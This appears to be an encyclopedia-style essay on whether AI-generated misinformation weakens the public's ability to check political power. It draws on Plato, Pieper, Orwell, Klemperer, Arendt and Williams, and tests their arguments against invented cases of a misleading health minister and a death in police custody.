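# AI-generated misinformation and the link between truthful public language and political power

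## What is claimed about AI, falsehood and political power?

AI-generated misinformation is false or misleading text, images, audio or video made by generative AI, which produces new material on request. Forgery, rumour and propaganda are far older than computers, but generative AI lets one person make in an afternoon what used to take a studio or a staff of writers. Public worry about this usually concerns elections, fraud and health. A more far-reaching worry, about power itself, draws on an older line of political thought that Josef Pieper, George Orwell and Hannah Arendt each developed in their own way. It holds that when public language loses its tie to truth, rulers become free to coerce people and to act as they please.

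Whether AI makes that danger worse depends on several separate claims about machines, psychology and government. Writers on the subject also use its main words loosely, and a few of the disputes are only about what those words mean.

### Lies, palters, bullshit and propaganda

In an invented example, a health minister is standing for re-election. Over the past year the number of people waiting for hospital treatment has risen from 400,000 to 500,000, though it fell slightly in the last month. She wants voters to think that things are getting better.

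If she knows that the list has grown and tells an interviewer that it has shrunk, she lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition: to lie is to tell another person something one believes is false, with the intention that they believe it is true. By this definition, a lie nobody believes is still a lie, and whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on the facts. If her officials gave her a wrong figure and she repeated it in good faith, she said something false without lying. The entry's example is a leader who sincerely but wrongly announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction.

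Her honest mistake is still misinformation in the broad sense of false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads in order to deceive, as when her party pays for a network of fake accounts to circulate a forged table of waiting times. Usage varies, and Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *False and Misleading Information*, an evidence review for the UK government, reserve "misinformation" for what people share without intent to harm. They acknowledge that this distinction is difficult to apply because intent is often hard to establish and can change as people pass an item on. For example, a voter who believes the forged table and sends it to his cousins is not trying to deceive anybody. Intent can sometimes be established, though, and legal records document the tobacco industry's deliberate deception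 at length.

Suppose the minister says only that waiting lists fell last month, which is true but misleading. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define paltering as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". Their example is Bill Clinton, who told an interviewer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The present tense made the sentence accurate, because the relationship had ended months before. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, suspect but have not measured that palters do more harm in total than lies, because they are harder to detect and easier to deny. Those features also give anyone who wants to deceive a reason to prefer palters. This is a problem for any remedy that tests statements one at a time, since a fact-checker who looked only at the literal claim would have to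 pass the minister's sentence.

Or perhaps the minister has never looked at the figures, and declares at a rally that no country on earth treats its patients faster because it sounds good. *On bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988) gives a philosophical definition of this kind of talk as essentially indifferent to how things really are. Frankfurt describes a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the divine guidance of the Founding Fathers because he wants his audience to think him a patriot, and who does not much care what they believe about American history. Bullshit need not be false. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy and whose fault lies in how it was made. The minister's boast could turn out to be correct by luck, but she would still be concealing that she was never trying to report anything.

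Frankfurt thought bullshit was worse than lying. A liar must believe she knows the truth and fit her falsehood around it, whereas a bullshitter ignores the truth and is willing to fake the context too. He argued that people who bullshit for long enough may lose the habit of attending to the facts at all. This is a plausible claim about the character of speakers, but it is not an experimental finding, and it leaves open whether bullshit leaves audiences worse informed than a well-made lie does. His account of why people bullshit is probably more useful here. They do it whenever they have to speak, or have the chance to speak, about more than they know, and public life constantly requires this of them.

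The term "propaganda" applies to campaigns more than to single sentences. Baird and colleagues define it as a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour for the propagandist's ends. In *What Is Propaganda?*, Jowett and O'Donnell write that when the word is used to emphasise purpose, it means an attempt to alter or maintain a balance of power in the propagandist's favour. The minister's rally, the fake accounts and the accurate figure for last month could all belong to one such campaign. Propaganda may also include a lot of evidence. Quaranto and Stanley, in *Propaganda*, discuss an 1896 book by Frederick Hoffman that is full of statistics. Hoffman rejected living conditions as an explanation for the high mortality of Black Americans but used them to explain the troubles of poor white immigrants.

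### What a language model does when it writes a sentence

A large language model is the kind of generative AI system that runs chatbots. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that came next in each passage. To write, the model computes probabilities for the next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Other generative systems make pictures, sound and video, including deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that depict a real person doing or saying something they did not.

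This first stage of training rewards similarity to what people write. Much of what people write is true, so likely sentences are often true, but they can be false when little has been written on a subject, when an error is popular, or when the user asks for something false. Developers then train the models further to give correct answers, and many connect them to search engines. Current systems are right far more often than a description of the first stage alone would suggest.

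Even when a chatbot's sentence is accurate, producing it is not the same as asserting it. A person who asserts something vouches for it, so listeners can ask how she knows and hold it against her if she was wrong. Nobody vouches for a chatbot's sentence in a comparable way until a person or company adopts it. A model that can write an accurate paragraph about waiting lists can also write an inaccurate one in the same assured tone and for the same price, unless its developer has managed to train it to refuse.

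Frankfurt's concept of bullshit only partly fits the output of language models. His bullshitter hides what he is up to, and it is disputed whether a language model has aims it could hide. The concept applies more clearly to a press officer who has a chatbot draft forty statements and releases them unread. If the officer knows the statements are false and wants the public to believe them, they are ordinary lies, since one person can lie to another through a machine.

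### Truthfulness, coercion and arbitrary power

Truth is what is in fact so, while truthfulness is the practice of trying to find out what is so and sincerely saying what one believes. The philosopher Bernard Williams divided truthfulness into two virtues, Accuracy and Sincerity, according to *Truth and Truthfulness*, a review of his last book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Accuracy is care in weighing the evidence before believing something. Someone can have both virtues and still be wrong. The reviewer imagines a member of an early society who has good evidence that a bear is coming and shouts a warning, when it is actually an enemy in a bear suit.

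Williams argued that people need trust, and that trust requires truthfulness. Truthfulness is a more sensible thing to ask of public life than truth, because no government could ensure that everything people say in public is true. But a government can maintain or wreck the statistical offices, courts and newspapers whose job is to find out what is true.

Williams also held that a liar exerts power over the person deceived by steering what that person believes and therefore chooses. It does not follow that lying is coercion, which in the narrow sense means making people act by force or threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* finds this sense, which excludes emotional manipulation, in most of the tradition from Aquinas onwards. John Stuart Mill used the word more widely, to include the pressure of public opinion. The narrow sense is more useful here because a wide enough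 definition would make every successful lie coercive, and the supposed link between falsehood and coercion would be true by definition.

Arbitrary power is power that its holder can use at will, because those subject to it cannot contest or check it. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop the idea, bases a theory of political freedom on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes his view that a person or group is free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". On this view, someone who has that capacity makes others less free even without using it.

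The hard case is a kind ruler, such as a gentle president who has abolished elections and closed the courts. Suppose that taxes are low, the hospitals work, and nobody is in prison for an opinion. If freedom means being left alone, the citizens have plenty of it. On Pettit's view they are unfree, because everything they enjoy depends on the president's continued goodwill. Pettit's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Republicanism* (2003), cites the American colonists' complaint that a Parliament with the power to take one penny from them had the power to take their last. In Persuasion he adds that Parliament repealed the Stamp Act while declaring that it could bring in such taxes whenever it wished.

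Some critics reply that this is only security against interference under another name. They ask what the citizens would lack if the gentle president were certain to stay gentle. Pettit answers that people can be made secure either by improving the master's character or by reducing his power over them, but that only reducing his power makes them free. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because nothing guarantees that an unchecked ruler will have a good character.

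"Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled, not random or unjust. A central bank has wide discretion but need not dominate anyone, so long as it answers to goals and limits that everybody understands. Philosophers disagree about what counts as control. On a procedural account, effective rules must constrain the power, and those rules must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. On a democratic account, the people subject to the power must themselves control it, directly or indirectly. Both accounts depend on information, because a rule restrains a ruler very little if nobody can establish whether the ruler kept it, and citizens cannot control a government if they cannot find out what it does. Pettit's list of republican safeguards includes official reasons that people can challenge and citizens who watch the government and contest its abuses.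 If falsehood does the kind of political damage that Arendt and the others feared, it probably does so by weakening these controls.

### The argument in four steps

The claim about AI and power then runs as follows.

1. AI makes false public content cheaper and more plentiful.
2. That content changes what people believe, or makes them doubt true information.
3. People who lack shared facts cannot contest what rulers do or coordinate against it.
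4. Uncontested power is arbitrary, and its holder can coerce at will.

Falling costs and a growing share of AI material among the falsehoods in circulation would be evidence for step 1. Baird and colleagues reviewed European fact-checkers' briefs from June 2021 to January 2026. The briefs did not track AI-generated content as a category before March 2023, but its share grew quickly and had reached 16% by 2025–26. However, fact-checkers choose what to check, so their briefs don't measure how much AI content people see, and most of the falsehoods they caught still needed no AI. The step would matter much less if propagandists already had more falsehoods than the public had attention for, because supply would never have been the constraint.

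Testing step 2 requires studies that compare people who saw the false content with similar people who did not, and that check whether any difference lasts. Baird and colleagues accept that there are clear cases of harm, such as preventable deaths after false health claims. They also warn that people are generally hard to persuade of things that conflict with their existing beliefs, and that researchers struggle to show causation. The first warning applies mainly to persuasion. Quaranto and Stanley point out that propaganda need not instil any belief, and that doubt is easier to create because the propagandist does not have to convince anyone of a specific claim that others could refute. They cite the Russian broadcaster RT, whose motto is "Question More". An experiment in which nobody believed the fakes would therefore count against only half of step 2, unless it also found that people still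 believed accurate reports.

Step 3 moves from psychology to politics. Cases in which an opposition failed because people could not establish what the government had done would support it. Cases in which people who disagreed about a great deal still held a government to account would count against it, as would movements that needed only a few readily available facts, such as the price of bread or a neighbour's disappearance. The word "cannot" is surely too strong. The defensible claim is that losing shared facts makes power harder to contest, and the evidence has to show how much harder.

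Step 3 can hold even if few people believe the lies. In the hospital example, suppose every patient knows from experience that treatment takes longer than it did, and none believes the minister. Each knows only her own case. To challenge the ministry in court, she needs figures that a judge will accept. Before she joins a protest that the police may break up, she wants some assurance that others will come. She may have neither if the official tables are worthless and forged documents circulate alongside genuine leaks. The patients all hold true beliefs but lack common knowledge. Surveys in which most people see through official falsehood therefore do not refute step 3, though it would count against the step if those same people could still prove misconduct and find one another.

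The first half of step 4 is nearly true by definition, since power that nobody can contest or check is arbitrary in Pettit's sense. But the public is not the only possible check on power. Courts, legislatures and rival parties may restrain a ruler even when most citizens don't know what to believe, which is one reason republicans have always wanted to divide power among several bodies. The step holds only if the confusion also reaches those bodies, or if they cannot act without the support of an informed public. A ruler also needs police and prisons to coerce anyone, and false content does not provide them. The strongest evidence for the step would come from countries where reliable public information broke down before the legal checks did. Finding falsehood and arbitrary power together is much weaker evidence, because a ruler who has already captured the courts and the press can lie freely.

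## How could corrupted language serve coercion?

The four steps are about false content, such as a forged table or a faked speech. Older writers worried at least as much about words themselves, because a ruler can do a great deal with terms like "pacification" that no fact-checker could mark wrong. Their argument applies mainly to steps 3 and 4, since it suggests how people might lose the means of objecting to power without being deceived about any particular fact.

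### Plato and the orator who beats the doctor

In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, Socrates asks Gorgias, a famous sophist, or paid teacher of rhetoric, what his art is good for. Gorgias answers that it gives men freedom for themselves and "the power of ruling over others" (Benjamin Jowett's translation, Project Gutenberg). He says that whoever can persuade the courts, the council and the assembly will have the doctor as his slave and the businessman making money for him.

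Gorgias boasts that he persuaded patients who had refused medicine or surgery from his brother, a physician. He adds that if a doctor and an orator competed before an assembly for the post of state physician, the orator would win. Socrates replies that belief differs from knowledge because only belief can be false. Orators don't have time to teach a large crowd about justice, so they leave it with belief but no knowledge. They don't need to know medicine either, as long as they can convince people who know none that they know more than the doctor.

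Gorgias defends rhetoric as a neutral skill. If a trained boxer hits his father, he argues, the city should blame the boxer, not the trainer. Socrates traps him with the premise that anyone who has learned what is just must be just. Jowett calls this refutation fallacious in his introduction, and most readers will probably agree. The dialogue's better argument against rhetoric is the account of flattery that follows. Flattery here means giving an audience what pleases it and passing this off as advice. Socrates compares the orator to a cook who poses as a doctor, serving what tastes good with no thought for what is healthy. He says that if children were the judges, the doctor would starve.

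Polus, a younger admirer of Gorgias, raises the subject of coercion. In the translation on Perseus, he asks whether orators, like despots, do not kill, banish and dispossess anyone they like, and he means this as praise. Socrates replies that orators and despots have the least power of anyone in the city, because they do what seems best to them without understanding, and real power must benefit its holder. This is a claim about happiness and does not refute Polus's political point, since an orator who could persuade a court that had the power to kill did not need police of his own.

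### Pieper's steps from speech to tyranny

Josef Pieper (1904–1997), a German Catholic philosopher who lived through the Nazi period, developed Plato's quarrel into a general theory in *Abuse of Language, Abuse of Power*, a book of about forty pages first published in 1974.

In a passage quoted in a Public Discourse essay, Pieper writes that words convey reality and that people speak in order to identify something real for someone. A doctor who tells a patient her test result does both. Pieper then argues that a speaker who gives up on the truth gives up on the listener too. Such a speaker "no longer considers the other as partner, as equal", and treats the listener as an object to manage. Pieper called this "speech without a partner", a phrase that Joel VanDerworp picks out in Classical Ed Review, and thought that it invariably turns into an instrument of power. A health minister's accurate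 remark that waiting lists fell last month is an example if she chose it for its effect on viewers and would have chosen a different fact if that had worked better.

Kelly, in *Joining the Dots between Language and Power*, quotes Pieper's claim that people who live among managed speech lose the ability to find the truth and eventually become "unable even to search for the truth", because a fictitious reality satisfies them. Pieper thought this could happen even to well-informed people, since a person could know a thousand details and still miss the heart of the matter. He concluded that such a public is vulnerable to "the reign of the tyrant", and he traced torture and concentration camps back to an almost imperceptible moment when "the word loses its dignity".

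These steps are not equally strong. The moral claim, that managed speech disrespects its listeners, is mostly persuasive but too sweeping. A defence barrister chooses her words to win, but she does not treat the jurors as objects, because they know her role and will also hear the prosecution. Gorgias may have helped his brother's patients by persuading them to accept treatment. Managed speech is presumably objectionable when listeners don't recognise it as managed, or have no chance to hear a reply.

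The claim that the public stops looking for the truth is a psychological prediction that needs evidence from actual audiences. People who notice that someone is managing them may become suspicious instead of docile. The final step in the argument is only that a docile public is vulnerable to tyranny, which also requires a would-be tyrant. VanDerworp reads Pieper as holding that Nazi and Soviet posters worked only after public discourse had gradually lost its connection to truth. Historians could test this order of events, and the claim would be false if the posters, censorship and beatings had all begun at the same time.

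### Hiding violence, removing words and flattering the audience

People who blame corrupted language for oppression may have quite different mechanisms in mind, and the evidence for each is different.

Euphemism is the most familiar way that corrupted language can serve coercion. In *Politics and the English Language*, Orwell (1946) described the political writing of his time as largely "the defense of the indefensible". In his examples, bombing villages and burning huts is called pacification, and driving millions of peasants off their farms is called a transfer of population. Orwell argued that such phrases let people name things without picturing them. He imagined a comfortable English professor who believes in killing opponents when it gets good results but cannot bring himself to say so. The professor writes instead of "a certain curtailment of the right to political opposition", and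 partly conceals his meaning even from himself.

Victor Klemperer studied the political language of Nazi Germany while living under it. He was a professor of Romance languages in Dresden until the Nazis dismissed him for his Jewish origins, and he escaped deportation because his wife counted as "Aryan". He took notes on posters, radio speeches and conversations on the bus, and published them in 1947. *The Language of the Third Reich* (2013), the English edition, recalls that the first word to strike him as specifically Nazi was *Strafexpedition*, or punitive expedition. He heard it shortly after Hitler came to power from a young engineer who had once been almost a foster son to him. The man told him on the telephone about a great day at work, when he and others had made some communists run a gauntlet of rubber truncheons and dosed them with castor oil. He called it "a proper punitive expedition".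 Klemperer hung up and never heard from him again.

Orwell's account doesn't quite fit this conversation, because the engineer described the beating openly and in some detail. By calling it punitive, he presented an assault as a punishment and implied that the victims were guilty of something. Publishing the facts is a good remedy for euphemism, but it would have made no difference to this man because he already knew them.

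A ruler might also try to remove the words that people need for dissent. *The Principles of Newspeak*, Orwell's appendix to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, describes an official language whose vocabulary shrinks every year. The aim is to make disloyal thoughts unthinkable, "at least so far as thought is dependent on words". "Free" survives only in sentences such as "This dog is free from lice". "All mans are equal" is still grammatical, but it means that everyone is the same size, which is obviously false.

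People who cite Newspeak tend to forget that qualification. In the appendix, speakers can still have vague hostile ideas, and they can say that Big Brother is ungood. But they cannot argue for this, because the language no longer has the necessary words. This narrower claim is more plausible. Suppose the minister's officials stop counting patients as "waiting" until they have a date for their operation. Patients without a date still know that they are waiting, but they have all lost the category they would need for a complaint, a newspaper story or a lawsuit. This damages public argument and coordination, the subject of step 3, far more than it damages private thought.

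Labinaz and Lo Faro (2023) explain in *More than words* that Klemperer thought the Nazis had taken over existing words and changed their value by constant use, while German lost its variety until radio, newspapers and ordinary conversation all sounded alike. He compared such words to "tiny doses of arsenic". According to The American Interest's *Victor Klemperer and the Decay of Political Language* (2020), people who had to repeat "the Jew Klemperer" often enough came to think of him as the Jew rather than as Victor Klemperer. Critics of Nazi language still turn to his book for its insights, among which Berg (2023) includes his remarks on hammering repetition.

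Labinaz and Lo Faro caution that Klemperer's evidence is anecdotal and that his book is a polemic with an educational purpose, not a scientific study. The book is excellent evidence of what people said, but weaker evidence that repeating it changed what they thought, since fear and ambition would have produced much of the same talk.

Some of Klemperer's own observations suggest otherwise. During the war, whenever the regime held a state funeral for a general, a rumour went round that Hitler had ordered his removal. Germans who heard the official language every day evidently did not always trust it. The Czech dissident Václav Havel later took up the separate question of why a regime would keep using phrases that few people believe. Klemperer's neighbours not only heard the same phrases repeatedly but also had little else to read or hear. Generative AI has made repetition very easy, but that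 does not by itself create the same kind of monopoly.

Flattery, the mechanism Plato described, can work without hiding anything or restricting vocabulary. Klemperer complained that the Nazis wore out the word "historical" by applying it to almost everything, including every speech by Hitler, the opening of each stretch of motorway and the victory of a German racing car. This surely also pleased audiences, since anyone who went to a harvest festival could feel that he had taken part in history. Flattery helps a ruler coerce some people by winning the consent of those he flatters. Samuel James, writing about Pieper in Mere Orthodoxy (2025), adds that clever language can intimidate, because each listener fears being the only one who doesn't understand it.

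### Leo XIV on words and force

Pope Leo XIV revived the argument in *Audience with Members of the Diplomatic Corps accredited to the Holy See* (2026), his address to ambassadors on 9 January. He said that recovering the meaning of words was perhaps one of the main challenges of the time. He warned that language was becoming a weapon for deceiving or striking at opponents, and complained that a diplomacy of force was replacing a diplomacy of dialogue. The essay in Public Discourse links the address to Pieper, whose argument it closely resembles.

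Leo also described a danger that exists even when everyone is sincere. He borrowed Augustine's image of two people who must stay together but do not know each other's language, so that either would find it easier to talk to his dog. People who cannot agree on what their words mean cannot negotiate, and they may resort to force.

He returned to the subject in May in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. In paragraphs 132 to 138 he writes of "pure power detached from truth", quotes Hannah Arendt, whose argument is about facts more than words, and calls truth a common good. In Catholic social thought, a common good is something people can only have together, such as peace. If truth is such a good, the minister's misleading remark harms even the viewers who see through it, because they too have lost a source that everyone could rely on.

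One passage of the January address is much more contentious. Leo said that "a new Orwellian-style language" was developing, especially in the West, and that it was meant to be inclusive but ended up excluding people who did not share its ideology. He connected it with threats to freedom of conscience, including for doctors who refuse to perform abortions, and with "so-called new rights" that he said restrict older ones. Many supporters of inclusive language would answer that the older vocabulary excluded them.

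### Telling corrupted language from disputed language

Almost every camp makes this accusation against its opponents, so the accusation alone proves very little. The essayist in Public Discourse applies the term Newspeak to "reproductive rights", and equally criticizes the American administration for calling a dead protester a domestic terrorist before any investigation. James finds the abuse of language in university presidents' testimony about antisemitism, in the vocabulary of the Covid pandemic, and in the dissident right's use of "effeminate" for any man who does not conform. Leo's critics have turned the charge on him, and Daily Compass' *Magnifica humanitas the thousand interpretations and a language barrier* criticizes cryptic and ambiguous expressions in the encyclical. Orwell thought all parties, from Conservatives to Anarchists, shared the fault.

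A change in a word's meaning is also weak evidence of corruption. In the summer of 1943, while doing forced labour, Klemperer argued with a fellow worker about the verb *aufziehen*, which means to wind up or set up. It had suggested salesmanship until Goebbels used it as praise. The other man objected that he remembered a neutral use from around 1920. Klemperer replied that he never looked for the first use of a word, because an earlier one always turns up. He had found *Untermensch*, "subhuman", in a novel by Theodor Fontane. He thought a word matters politically once a group takes it into common use. The original meaning is therefore not a standard of purity. For example, "citizen" once excluded women, and few people regard its broader meaning as a corruption.

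Words also control thought less tightly than Newspeak's designers hoped. Orwell believed that people can think of concrete objects without words, and that speakers can reverse the decay of a language. He credited the jeers of a few journalists with killing off "leave no stone unturned", though people still use the phrase. Euphemisms also lose their power to conceal. "Concentration camp" began as an administrative term, but it now brings to mind what happened in the camps. The critic George Steiner, quoted in the Public Discourse essay, was more pessimistic and thought that Nazism had damaged the German language itself. Orwell had guessed that dictatorship had done the same to German, Russian and Italian, but admitted that he did not know enough to check.

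A neutral test for corrupted language would have to work without first settling the political dispute. Pieper's criterion is whether the speaker is committed to the truth. Seiter argues in *Josef Pieper and the Danger of Sophistry* that Pieper sees sophistry as above all a disposition. Outsiders can rarely observe that. Leo asks for words that express clear realities unequivocally, but honest people mean different things by "justice" because they disagree about justice. Orwell's complaint about "democracy" is more useful. He objected to speakers who have a private definition and let their listeners assume another, and a listener can check for this by asking what the speaker means.

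This suggests testing a phrase by asking the speaker to restate it as a plain account of who did what to whom, then seeing whether the phrase still serves its purpose. "Pacification" fails because it is useful only while listeners lack the plain account. "Reproductive rights" passes because campaigners will readily say that it includes abortion, their opponents know this, and the two sides disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Leo's phrase "unborn child" passes for the same reason. Both terms are loaded, but neither prevents anyone from knowing what the argument is about. "Domestic terrorist" is a factual accusation, so an official who makes it before anyone has investigated fails the test, much as the engineer did with his punitive expedition.

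Whether language is coercive also depends on what happens to people who use a different word. In *The Corruption of the Word and the Displacement of Reality*, Pieper lists "autocratic terminology with no room for dialogue" among the kinds of speech to oppose. A vocabulary becomes coercive in the narrow sense when people must use it under threat, as when Jews in Nazi Germany had to announce themselves as "the Jew". Leo's complaint to the diplomats depends on which inclusive language he meant, and he gave no examples. An employer's style guide that recommends a new term is only persuasion, but a fine for using the old term would be coercion, as would a law that forbids teachers to use the new one.

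An official who applied the test and had the power to enforce the results could easily abuse it. Leo does not claim that role for the Church. In a passage that Return to Order's *Magnifica Humanitas* quotes with disapproval, he writes that the Church "does not claim to possess a monopoly on truth". It is safer for the test to be applied by journalists, opponents and ordinary listeners, who can ask for a plain account and publish the answer. The test will not detect flattery, because a flatterer can speak plainly and threaten nobody. Plato's contest between the cook and the doctor suggests a rougher check for flattery, which is to ask whether the speaker has ever told the audience anything it did not want to hear.

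## Why does limiting power depend on shared facts?

Asking an official for a plain account of who did what to whom is useful only if somebody can check whether it is true. The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), who fled Nazi Germany and later settled in the United States, thought rulers could damage the factual record more easily than anything else. She took up the subject after publishing *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her report on the trial of an organiser of the Holocaust, because she was amazed by how many lies people told about the book and the facts in it.

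### Why facts are easier to lose than theorems

Arendt's *Truth and Politics* (1967) distinguishes rational truth, such as mathematics, science and philosophy, from factual truth, which concerns events and deeds. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes suspected that rulers would burn the geometry books if geometry ever threatened anyone's right to rule. Arendt thought someone might eventually work out the geometry again. But nobody can work out by reasoning alone that Trotsky, whom Soviet history books left out, helped to lead the Russian Revolution.

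Events could always have gone differently, so a true report may look no more likely than a false one. Real events are often surprising, while a liar can fit his story to what the audience expects. People also learn about most events from witnesses, who are unreliable, and from documents, which anyone can suspect of being forged. When witnesses disagree, people can only turn to other witnesses, most of whom may be lying.

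She was probably too pessimistic about recovering lost facts. The Soviet secret police shot thousands of Polish officers in 1940, and Moscow blamed the Germans for decades before admitting responsibility in 1990. The evidence survived in graves and files, but it did not restrain Stalin. A fact can limit the power of the people responsible only if it comes out while they are still in office.

People can limit power without agreeing about what events mean. Arendt tells a story in which a German representative asked Georges Clemenceau, the former French prime minister, what future historians would say about responsibility for the First World War. He said he didn't know, but he was certain they would not say that Belgium invaded Germany. Arendt argued that each generation may rearrange the facts from its own perspective but may not alter them. "Freedom of opinion is a farce unless factual information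 is guaranteed," she wrote. She also noticed that free countries have their own way of losing facts. They treat unwelcome ones, such as Germany's support for Hitler, as opinions, which requires no forgery.

### Hiding a fact and destroying it

In Arendt's view, political lies used to be mostly about secrets or intentions. A diplomat might deceive a foreign enemy about a treaty while he and his colleagues still knew the truth. The rest of the record stayed intact, so historians could later find the lie by noticing that other facts did not fit it.

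The organised lying of the twentieth century concerned facts that practically everybody knew. It aimed at the liar's own public, and it tried to replace the whole record so that nothing would look out of place. Arendt describes this as destroying a fact rather than hiding it. She thought that when Trotsky learned that the official history denied he had played any part in the Revolution, he must have known that the regime meant to kill him. Replacing the record also took a lot of work. In a 1935 memorandum, Soviet officials wondered what to do with old speeches by disgraced leaders, and with writings by Lenin that one of those leaders had edited.

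Arendt found a similar habit in democracies. Charles de Gaulle based his policies on the idea that France was one of the victors of the Second World War, and Konrad Adenauer on the idea that Nazi barbarism had affected only a small percentage of Germans. But anyone in France or West Germany could contradict them in print.

Her later essay "Lying in Politics", published in The New York Review of Books in 1971, is about the Pentagon Papers, the US Defense Department's secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. Officials had issued phony body counts, and subordinates in the field wrote progress reports knowing their superiors would judge them by those reports. Policymakers disregarded the intelligence agencies' accounts, which were remarkably accurate. The lies were meant mainly for Americans, especially Congress.

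The officials who lied about the Vietnam War failed to destroy the factual record. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Lying and Politics* (2011) points out that the factual lies were known before *The New York Times* printed the Pentagon Papers. Arendt thought that reality normally defeats a liar because he can never produce enough falsehood to cover all the facts, "even if he enlists the help of computers". Generative AI lets him produce far more, but his fakes must still agree with everything else people can check, and volume alone does not help with that.

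### What constant lying does to people

Arendt thought that when a regime lies about everything, the surest long-term result is a peculiar cynicism rather than belief in the lies. People refuse to believe anything, however well established, and lose "the sense by which we take our bearings in the real world".

Arendt argues that a regime that falsifies history to suit its present policy must do so again when the policy changes, so it replaces pages in encyclopedias and removes the names of people it praised the year before. People can tell from these changes that the regime is lying, but not what the truth is. She quotes Montaigne's remark that if falsehood had only one face, we could believe the opposite of what a liar told us.

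In a chapter added to later editions of *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), her book on Nazism and Stalinism, Arendt argues that the ideal subject of a totalitarian regime is someone who no longer distinguishes fact from fiction, rather than a convinced Nazi or Communist. Exposing a lie can disillusion a convinced follower, but it has little effect on someone who never expected the truth. Arendt writes that when such people saw proof that their leaders had lied, they would claim to have known it all along and admire the leaders' cleverness.

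Her evidence for all this comes from observation and history, not measurement. She also describes two processes that are easy to confuse. In "Truth and Politics" people lose the ability to tell true from false, while in "Lying in Politics" they disregard the difference because their lives depend on acting as though they trusted the regime. Frightened people may know perfectly well what is true and speak openly again as soon as the danger passes, as many in Eastern Europe did in 1989. Complete cynicism must also be rare, since even the most disillusioned citizens believe their neighbours about which shop has bread. But they lose trust in public sources, which they would need to challenge a government.

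### Williams's argument from tyranny

Bernard Williams gave a more economical argument in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He did not assume that governments should be as honest as private individuals. He thought that a government responsible for its citizens' security needs secrecy, and would be lucky to avoid deceiving anyone. Williams nevertheless argued that people who fear tyranny should want truthfulness in government:

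1. Governments have unusual powers and opportunities, so they tend to do illegitimate things, as well as incompetent ones, and they want to conceal both.
2. Citizens have an interest in somebody checking these actions.
3. Nobody can check them without true information.
4. It is not enough to inform a few insiders, such as senior legislators. If they are independent of the government, it has a reason to deceive them too. If they are close to it, they may be part of the threat.
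5. The truth should therefore be available, with some restrictions, to everyone whom the government might tyrannise.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A government may want to deceive a hostile committee but fail, and rival insiders might together catch most abuses without telling the public everything. The premise still shows that relying on insiders is risky, which may be all Williams needed.

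Williams acknowledged the argument's limits. A tyranny that persecutes an unpopular minority may welcome publicity, so the truth does not always restrain it. He also wondered who needed to hear the argument, since tyrants will ignore it and their victims already know it. Cross (2019), in *Analysing political deception*, adds that Williams seems to give no reason to want true information about power that does not look tyrannical. Cross argues that applying the argument requires political analysis, and that this analysis overcomes both difficulties. This seems right at least about power that looks harmless, because citizens often need the information to find out whether it is.

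Williams also denied that free speech alone will supply the truth. In a commercial market for news, messages often win attention for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Courts and universities, which exist to find things out, regulate speech heavily, including who may speak and for how long. He thought the market was fairly good at exposing particular outrages, but worse at sustaining the institutions that resist tyranny over time. His argument is about whether true information is available, and Arendt's concern with cynicism adds the requirement that people be able to recognise it.

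### A death in custody

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a young man at a demonstration one evening. Officers beat him, and by morning he is dead. The interior minister announces that he had a heart attack.

A court can convict the officers whatever the public believes, but it needs evidence that meets a high standard of proof. This probably means a post-mortem by a doctor who does not work for the police, the custody register, camera footage with a documented history, and a cellmate who is not too frightened to testify. The court also needs a judge whom the minister cannot dismiss.

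A newspaper can act sooner and on less evidence. If a nurse leaks the post-mortem report, the editor needs a way to authenticate it, such as a second copy from the hospital or a doctor who will confirm it. She also needs readers to trust her paper more than an anonymous account that posts a different report.

Voters cannot examine a post-mortem report, so they need to trust some court, newspaper or inquiry enough to accept its finding. They also need to expect that others will accept it, because one voter cannot remove a minister. They don't have to agree about whether the police are generally brutal. Some may know exactly what happened and vote for the minister anyway, as Williams's point about unpopular minorities would predict.

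Suppose now that everyone knows the police falsify registers, and that several forged post-mortem reports are circulating alongside the real one. The officers' lawyer does not have to prove a heart attack, because reasonable doubt is enough for an acquittal. The editor may hold the story, or print it and persuade only people who already distrusted the minister. Voters then follow their parties, and the minister escapes even though hardly anyone believes him.

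This example also shows a weakness in dividing power among several bodies. Courts, newspapers and legislatures all depend here on the same register and the same post-mortem, so damage to those records weakens all these checks at once. One trustworthy institution can also help the others. If an independent coroner finds that the man died of a beating, the editor can quote her finding and voters can rely on it.

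Legal rules can make up for some missing evidence. The European Court of Human Rights generally expects a government to explain convincingly how someone in its custody died, so a government that has lost its records may lose the case. But this rule requires proof that the person was in custody, and without a record of the arrest, nobody knows there is a death to investigate. Arendt describes totalitarian police prisons as "holes of oblivion" that left neither a body nor a grave. When an SS commandant mistakenly told a Frenchwoman that her husband had died in a camp, his superiors ordered all the commandants never to release such information.

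### Is truth itself a kind of coercion?

Arendt saw a serious objection to her own position. She wrote in "Truth and Politics" that truth has "a despotic character" in politics. People can argue with an unwelcome opinion or compromise over it, but an unwelcome fact remains true whether or not anyone consents to it. It closes debate, and she thought debate was the essence of political life. She even suggested that tyrants hate truth because it is a coercive force they cannot monopolise.

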